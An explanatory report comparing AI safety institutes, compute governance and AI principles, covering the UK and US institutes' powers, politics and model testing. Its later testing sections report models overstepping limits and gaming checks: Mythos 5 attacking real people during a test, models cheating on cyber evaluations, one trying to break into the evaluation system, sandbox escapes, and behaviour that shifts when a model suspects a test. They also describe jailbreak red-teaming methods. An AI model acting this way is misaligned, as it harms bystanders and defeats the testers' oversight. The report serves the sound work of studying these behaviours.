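# AI safety institutes, compute governance and AI principles: how their aims, powers and effects differ

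## What are the three approaches, and what is each meant to achieve?

Governments, international bodies and campaigners try to steer the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in three main ways. AI safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Compute governance uses rules on chips, data centres and cloud services to influence who can build which AI ("compute" means the processing power used to train or run a model). AI principles are texts that set out general aims for the technology, such as fairness, transparency or safety, usually without legal force. Institutes and compute rules mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few developers able to train them, while principles tend to cover all kinds of AI.

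All three approaches are recent. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 aims, came out of a conference of academics, company researchers, lawyers and philosophers. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. On 7 October 2022 the United States announced broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two safety institutes in November 2023, and IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank brief, later counted similar bodies in five other jurisdictions.

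### How developers make a frontier model

Much of what an approach can achieve depends on when in a model's lifecycle it applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides that lifecycle into six stages and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer first gathers an immense number of examples from across the internet and filters out duplicates and some harmful material. Pre-training comes next and uses most of the chips. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A run lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which developers either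 own or rent from cloud companies.

This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but needs more work before it is very useful. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by training it on examples from one field or by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and tests it between rounds until the results are good enough. Engineers then build the model into a product, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

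A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers use the model over the internet, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of such an open-weight model. In the last stage, monitoring, the developer watches how people use the system and updates it.

The order is less tidy in practice. Companies also use models internally, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about that use. They also report that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. So a rule based only on the pre-training run will miss some of what makes a model powerful, and a test at launch may come after the company has been using the model for some time.

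### Where each approach acts, and to what end

Compute governance acts earliest, before and during training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to control than the other two inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, which makes them hard to keep from anyone, whereas chips are physical objects made by very few manufacturers, so a government can count or withhold them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

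Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use computing power to govern AI. It could find out who is training what, which they call visibility. It could change the allocation of chips, so that some developers get more and others fewer. And it could enforce other rules by cutting off the supply of chips to those who break them. Chips also matter after training, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI compute is used to run finished models for users. A developer short of chips may therefore be able to build a model but not offer it widely.

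Compute governance is meant to control who can build or run powerful AI systems, but people want that control for very different reasons. Sastry and colleagues want it for public safety and fair access. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2022 chip rules by citing China's weapons programmes, military decision-making and surveillance of its own citizens, and its announcement does not discuss the safety of AI models. Both efforts count as compute governance, so the term alone does not show which aim a speaker has in mind.

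Safety institutes produce knowledge about AI models. They do most of their work around release, when a model is more or less finished and a test result can still affect what happens to it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The case for a state body was that developers were doing most of the testing of the most advanced systems themselves, outsiders could not verify the results, and tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

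The department did not make the institute a regulator or give it responsibility for release decisions. The institute would not declare any system safe, and companies would share information voluntarily. It took the name AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, but it still describes its job in much the same way, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

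Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI below) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it took the name that now heads its page at NIST, its parent agency, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its core work is making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The page also lists duties that have little to do with safety as its founders understood it in 2023. CAISI compares American systems with those of adversaries, and it represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. It also tests some models after release, such as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was released in June 2026.

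AI principles are meant to shape developers' intentions at every stage, starting with the choice of research goals. The Asilomar list, for example, runs from research funding to the control of systems that improve themselves. The OECD's text sets out five values for those who build and use AI and five recommendations for governments. Both aim to create shared expectations. If enough governments and companies accept the same principles, a developer that departs from them will be expected to explain why, and lawmakers in different countries will have a common starting point. This aim is modest, and pursuing it doesn't require access to models or control over chips.

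### Binding law, soft law and promises

A rule is binding law when someone has a legal duty to follow it and a court or public authority can act if they do not. Soft law carries political or reputational weight, but no court enforces it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) classes technical standards, certification schemes and statements of principle as soft law, and observes that they have multiplied much faster than statutes. The OECD's AI principles take the form of an OECD recommendation, which is a typical example of soft law. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a government that adheres to a recommendation makes a political commitment, and others expect it to try to carry the text out. The AI principles have 47 adherents, none of which can take another to court for failing to follow them.

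The wording of a document is a poor guide to its force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 laws, codes and strategies, and found 94 requirements that use the word "must", most of them outside binding law. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own. (That figure makes the gap look a little wider than it is, since the half includes France and Germany, where EU law applies directly.)

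Binding law can also be weaker than it seems, because it may depend on further rules or legislation. A statute may create a duty but leave its operation to rules that officials have yet to write, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Council of Europe's AI treaty frames its obligations as principles, which each ratifying country must put into effect through its own law.

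Voluntary commitments are easy to confuse with principles because neither creates a legal duty. A principle is a general aim addressed to everyone, such as the Asilomar line "AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". A voluntary commitment is a specific promise that a named company makes in public, for example to let outsiders test its models before release. An outsider can fairly easily check whether a company published a report by the date it promised, but it is hard to judge whether the company has honoured a general aim such as safety.

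The best-known promises are those that leading American developers made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the international AI summits as an important source of further promises. Many companies now also publish a safety framework, which describes how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. They add that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

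### Four questions for comparing them

The descriptions below explain what each approach typically lets people observe, who makes the decisions, whom it binds and what happens if someone refuses.

| | What can it observe? | Who decides? | Whom does it bind? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety institutes** | A model's abilities and safeguards, as far as the developer gives access | The developer decides on release; the institute gives it the findings | Nobody by law; developers take part by agreement | No legal penalty; the institute can still test a model that is on the market |
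| **Compute governance** | The number, place and use of chips; the size of a training run | Officials who grant licences; lawmakers who set thresholds | Chip makers, exporters and cloud companies; sometimes developers | No licence and no chips; penalties for breaking the rules |
| **High-level principles** | Nothing directly | Each developer or government, for itself | Nobody by law; adhering governments politically | Criticism at most |

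Institutes and compute rules give a government different kinds of information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that inspectors could verify, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has and roughly where it is. Nobody can yet reliably verify what goes on inside a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues concede that the compute behind a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do. An institute can measure abilities much more directly by giving the model tasks, but a developer can decline to have its model tested before release. At least in theory, the two approaches are more useful together than apart.

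Export controls, which are laws against sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a licence, restrict sellers in order to limit what buyers can obtain. The American rules of 2022 were meant to hold back Chinese supercomputing and chipmaking, but it is the seller of the chips or chipmaking equipment who must obtain the licence. Officials apply a presumption of refusal to equipment bound for advanced chip factories under Chinese ownership. A Chinese AI developer may be unable to find a supplier who is allowed to sell to it, even if it has broken no rule.

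The approaches differ most in what happens when someone refuses a check. Alongside the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a timetable for cases in which a foreign government blocks an American check on how a buyer uses the goods. After 60 days without a check, the bureau adds the buyer to a list of parties whose good faith it could not verify. After a further 60-day process, the buyer can be moved to the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it much American technology. A company that declines to let AISI see a model before launch faces no comparable penalty.

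### Instruments that combine the approaches

Some institutions combine approaches from more than one row of the table. The European AI Office, set up within the European Commission, evaluates general-purpose models much as a safety institute does, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and developers of the most advanced models have extra duties concerning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to a law firm's bulletin, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual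 turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer can be penalised for refusing its tests, even though they may look much like AISI's.

Compute rules can also be combined with testing. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, and that duty may not involve chips at all. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers planning a larger run had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had used that much compute as of February 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter version that computer scientists have discussed, in which a developer would notify its government before a large training run and the cloud company would confirm the notice before providing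 access to the chips. Such a system could grow into licensing, in which only certified developers could train models at that scale.

AI principles can become part of binding law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the EU took the AI Act's definition of an "AI system" from the OECD. The definition comes from a recommendation that no court enforces, but it now helps determine which products are covered by a law that carries fines.

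## What powers do national safety institutes have, and who controls them?

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and they cannot order changes to it or stop its release. An Associated Press article about CAISI, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares this with car safety, where American officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards for manufacturers. An AI safety institute can run something like the crash test, but only if the developer gives it access to the unreleased model.

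### The original design

IAPS groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because they began with the same basic features. They were technical bodies inside government, with no regulatory powers. They had a clear mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, and were not responsible for all AI matters in their countries.

Safety institutes are designed around testing, and IAPS describes three functions that support it: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly experimental and includes efforts to build up AI safety as a field. Cooperation means bringing governments, companies and researchers together, which is easier for a body with both technical knowledge and state backing. Institutes come closest to making rules when they work on standards. In Japan and the United States, this work meant developing common procedures with a light-touch approach,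 whereas the EU's equivalent body helps set standards that feed into regulation.

The institutes cannot demand access to models, so they negotiate for it. CAISI signs a memorandum of understanding with each developer, a document that records what the two parties intend to do but is usually not legally binding.

Neither institute has gained regulatory powers since IAPS described them, but both have new names and focus more on national security. The American institute has also become much less independent of the White House.

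### The British institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government had been running since April 2023, according to the OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It was the first government-backed AI safety body in the world and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its press release on the institute's new name, DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset".

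AISI's remit changed along with its name. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also work with defence and security bodies, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The minister added that its work does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which the department deals with elsewhere.

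AISI took on more work on crime and hostile uses of AI, but people worried mainly about biased hiring systems will have to seek help elsewhere in government, so the OECD database's description of this as a broader mandate is only half right. The government made the change without passing a law. Ministers could change the institute's remit again just as easily, so its independence depends largely on their restraint.

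The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT. The same description appears at the foot of its web pages, including the page for the report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026).

AISI has nevertheless been close to the centre of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised to appoint a new adviser, who may not have the same link to AISI. The institute also has close ties to the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British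 communications intelligence agency. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete.

The AI Security Institute reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It describes itself as a startup inside government and has put more than £15 million into research grants. The pace seems to have been hard on some staff. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reports that doctors have signed several off work with stress.

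### The American institute

The Biden administration put its institute inside NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in 2024. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, dropping "Safety" in June 2025 and adding "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, in autumn 2026.

For a while in 2026, CAISI seemed about to become more important. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had signed new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements, so it now had agreements with five leading American developers. A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models.

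The centre's position weakened at the same time. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in that April to remove Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job as CAISI's head. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted the description of the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

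Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director ever since. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre tests its products. A developer may well prefer one competent federal tester to a series of improvised political decisions.

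In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the industry. Others think that being nearer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

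The optimists have a point, because Britain's AISI seems to have gained from its closeness to the Prime Minister. Transformer credits it with more influence across government than CAISI has. But AISI still publishes its research. If CAISI doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the White House is listening to CAISI's testers or pressuring them.

The White House does not appear to have listened much to CAISI so far. Shortly before the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline, CAISI appears to have tested the technology, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning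 models with human intentions. But no federal official or company has a legal duty to act on CAISI's advice.

### How large is the gap in funding?

The Associated Press put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer wrote in July 2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The figures differ mainly because the two outlets counted CAISI's money differently.

The Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular allocation of $10 million a year, and eight times that is $80 million. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology modernisation fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years. This brings the year's total to about $15 million, and "almost six times" that is a little under $90 million. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

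The lower ratio reflects what CAISI can spend this year, but the higher one is a better guide to its long-term position because the loan will run out. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

Congress has considered narrowing the gap. The draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

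### Institutes in other countries

The OECD's database lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries that modelled their institutes on the British one. India, Australia and China have since set up their own bodies. These institutes and bodies differ despite their similar names.

| Country | Body | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, launched February 2024 | A public agency that promotes information technology |
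| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, designated May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, launched November 2024 | A state electronics and telecommunications laboratory |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched November 2024 | The industry ministry, with much of the research done elsewhere |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | A network of universities and other partners under a government programme |
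| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | The industry department |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, launched February 2025 | An association of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks |

Japan's institute is the closest to the original design. Singapore and South Korea gave the job to existing research organisations, which is quicker than building a new office but puts the testers further from ministers. South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI, because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. The Chinese association represents China's AI safety researchers abroad and is not a single state laboratory with its own testing programme.

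None of these countries is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their institutes have even less bargaining power than AISI does. One answer is to share the work. In November 2024 ten members, including the European Union and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. India and China were not among the founders. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This name also drops the word "safety", but it fairly describes what the members can do together, which is to compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no authority over developers or its own members.

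Institutes also make bilateral agreements. AISI and CAISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. In May 2026 AISI agreed to exchange research findings and good testing practice with its Australian counterpart, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June, according to AISI's blog. These agreements help institutes learn from one another but do not oblige developers to give any institute a model.

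### Access depends on the developer and on Washington

In September 2026 it became clear that the developer's consent might not be enough to secure AISI's access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not evaluate before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Similar American organisations did get access. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

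A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

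Yet AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to de Zoete, whom Koopman quotes. The two accounts may be compatible. The White House had asked for American tests to come first, so British tests could still take place before the launch if the developer allowed enough time. Or the policy may have been less consistent than the official described.

Anthropic's reasons are also uncertain. In its announcement, the company gave no safety or commercial argument for leaving AISI out. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access at home and abroad. Politico concluded that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request, and the company declined to comment.

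On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times published Reuters' account as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate comment from the president's representatives or the two companies, so the Telegraph's report was the only source for the reversal at that point.

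Later events support the Telegraph's story. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, and its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) has a section on testing by AISI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review by Mowshowitz (2026), lists this section in its contents. As far as the public record shows, AISI missed the pre-release testing of only one model from one company.

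The episode still matters because the White House needed only a request, not a change in the law or an announced decision, to interrupt an arrangement on which AISI's work depends. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relies on reporting by CNBC, the administration must now also approve which organisations join the programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most restricted models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 through its programme, Project Glasswing. The White House describes participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this.

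### Would an institute do better with legal powers?

The simplest argument for an institute without legal powers is speed. Britain had a working institute within months because nobody had to draft a statute, define a "frontier model" in law or wait for Parliament. AISI can also change its tests as models change, whereas a regulator whose tests could lead to penalties would have to give companies more warning and allow them to appeal.

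Supporters also argue that companies will be more open with a body that cannot punish them. If a developer shows a regulator an unreleased model with a serious weakness, the regulator may use it as evidence for a fine. Showing the same model to AISI is much less risky, and AISI may help fix the weakness for free. This argument is plausible, and the access AISI has had is some evidence for it. But leading developers also have commercial and political reasons to cooperate with governments, so it is hard to know how much of their openness is due to the lack of penalties.

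An institute in this position needs the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to examine. IAPS notes criticism that the institutes' relations with industry, though productive, have been so close that they might affect the institutes' impartiality. An institute that fears losing access might choose gentler tests or soften its reports without any outsider seeing it.

AISI has published findings about at least one incident that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated and in October published a critical account of the model's behaviour, including its poor justifications for treating its targets as simulated. A few weeks later, the system card for Anthropic's next Mythos model still included AISI's tests. This is only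 one case, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished AISI for its candour.

In 2026 governments obstructed the institutes more than developers did. The White House removed CAISI's director, stopped its publications and asked companies to hold models back from AISI. A power to compel developers would have prevented none of this. CAISI needs that power less than it needs protection from its own government, such as a mandate in law, a secure budget and a right to publish. The AI Security and Innovation Act would provide part of this protection by writing the centre's present role into statute, which would make it harder for a hostile administration to remove.

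Britain's position is different, and calls for regulation there are growing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" between those calls and its role in keeping the country in touch with developments in the United States and China. If Parliament gave AISI a right to test any frontier model before its sale in Britain, developers who wanted British customers would have to cooperate, and AISI would no longer depend on their goodwill for those models. But that right would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations, and a developer that disliked the tests could keep other models out of Britain in the same way.

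## How does an institute test a model, and do developers act on the results?

AISI and CAISI test what a model can do and how hard it is to get past its safeguards. A company can often repair a weak safeguard in days but cannot easily remove an ability from a finished model, so most of the known effects of government testing are repairs to safeguards.

### What the testers receive

Testers can do only part of this work with an ordinary customer account. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed public descriptions of testers' access on 12 September 2025, each covering its own work with the two institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received "helpful-only" versions of the company's models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. An ordinary model may refuse a question about a dangerous virus, and the refusal does not show whether it could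 answer.

OpenAI also gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It turned off some protections during the tests so that AISI could examine the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Anthropic gave both institutes a similar range of material. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on known weaknesses, and direct access to the scores of its classifiers, which are programs that read a conversation and flag harmful content. Testers can use the scores to see whether a failed attack came close and adjust the next one.

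AISI's testers have more help than any real attacker. OpenAI points out that some of the failures they found would be much harder for malicious users to find. A long list of flaws from a government test therefore does not directly measure the danger to the public.

### Choosing the risks and setting the tasks

The institutes concentrate on risks of large-scale harm, mainly from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the AI system. Cyber abilities are the easiest to measure because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In a "capture-the-flag" task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI sorts these tasks into four difficulty levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and averages each model's results over several runs.

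Biology tests are harder to score automatically. A written plan for an experiment contains no set answer that a program can check for, so a person or another AI model has to judge its quality. If a model does the judging, the testers must check its judgments too, and AISI has published a statistical method for doing so. In a more practical test, AISI had coding agents try to rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

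To assess the risk of loss of control, AISI has tested whether models can copy themselves, break out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or sabotage AI safety research. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A score on any of these tasks means little unless readers know how hard the task is for people. AISI assigns difficulty levels that give a rough idea, and for longer tasks it estimates how many hours a human would need. These estimates are weaker evidence than timed trials with experts, but much cheaper.

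### Attacking the safeguards

Testing safeguards involves more human judgement. Specialists in "red-teaming" act as attackers and look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a way round a model's safety rules that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic reports that the government teams built software that improves attacks automatically. In one case, the software turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

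In this kind of test, the institute and the developer work in repeated rounds. From May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases.

The developer therefore learns the results first and in much more detail than the public. AISI later publishes some of them in blog posts and technical reports, and developers may include a summary in the system card. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI has published much less since the administration stopped CAISI's assessment reports in June 2026.

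### A worked example: attacking a simulated company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within two weeks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI considered these tasks too narrow, because a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. It had therefore built The Last Ones, a "cyber range" that simulates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish.

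Mythos Preview made ten attempts. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes out of ten would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. AISI did not give this interval. Its chart shows the average number of completed steps, with a band from the worst to the best attempt at each level of token use.

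The result is better evidence that Mythos Preview can complete such an attack than of how often it would succeed. In a follow-up test, a newer version took over the network in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's findings as quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* adds that Anthropic had given this version to its partners too.

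The score could be too low or too high as a guide to real attacks. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so it would probably have scored higher with a larger limit. But the simulated company had no staff defending it and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had gained access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

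Cheating is another source of error, as a model may reach the flag without using the skill under test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It uses a monitoring program to detect cheating and treats the detected rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

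### What if the model suspects a test?

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual, so testers would overestimate its safety. It might also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives results for a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one pre-deployment test, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model did not necessarily change its behaviour in those cases, since a model can consider the possibility, dismiss it and carry on.

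Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's use of tools that read a model's internal states during simulated conversations. The readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

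*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. Fable 5.2, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.2, was given a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut and took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work "very tentative" and chose the prompt change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

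OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where agents working on long tasks met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and wrong descriptions.

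These results are compatible. The sentence that made Fable 5.2 more honest announced a test but also said that the test measured behaviour. What a model infers about the testers' aims may affect it more than whether it suspects a test. If so, more realistic tests would only partly help.

Good behaviour in a test has therefore become weaker evidence for an institute, though bad behaviour is still informative. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In simulations based on that incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

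### From a line in a system card to a repaired flaw

The weakest sign that a developer has taken notice of a test is a mention in a system card. It shows that the result reached the company and that the company was willing to publish it. In its card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity and included it for transparency. (The partner was presumably not AISI, which did not test that model before release.)

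Cards can also give a rough idea of which testers contribute most. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are consistent with this. They include AISI's tests of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), its safeguards, and how easily other systems can monitor it, but do not mention CAISI.

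The reported difference between AISI and CAISI is plausible, given AISI's larger staff and budget, but headings alone cannot confirm it. In its card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed cyber evaluations by both institutes at a subheading level that the contents page for GPT-5.6 omits. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a section titled "External testing", with no tester named in the title. Credits in a public card also don't cover all of an institute's work, particularly if some of it concerns national security.

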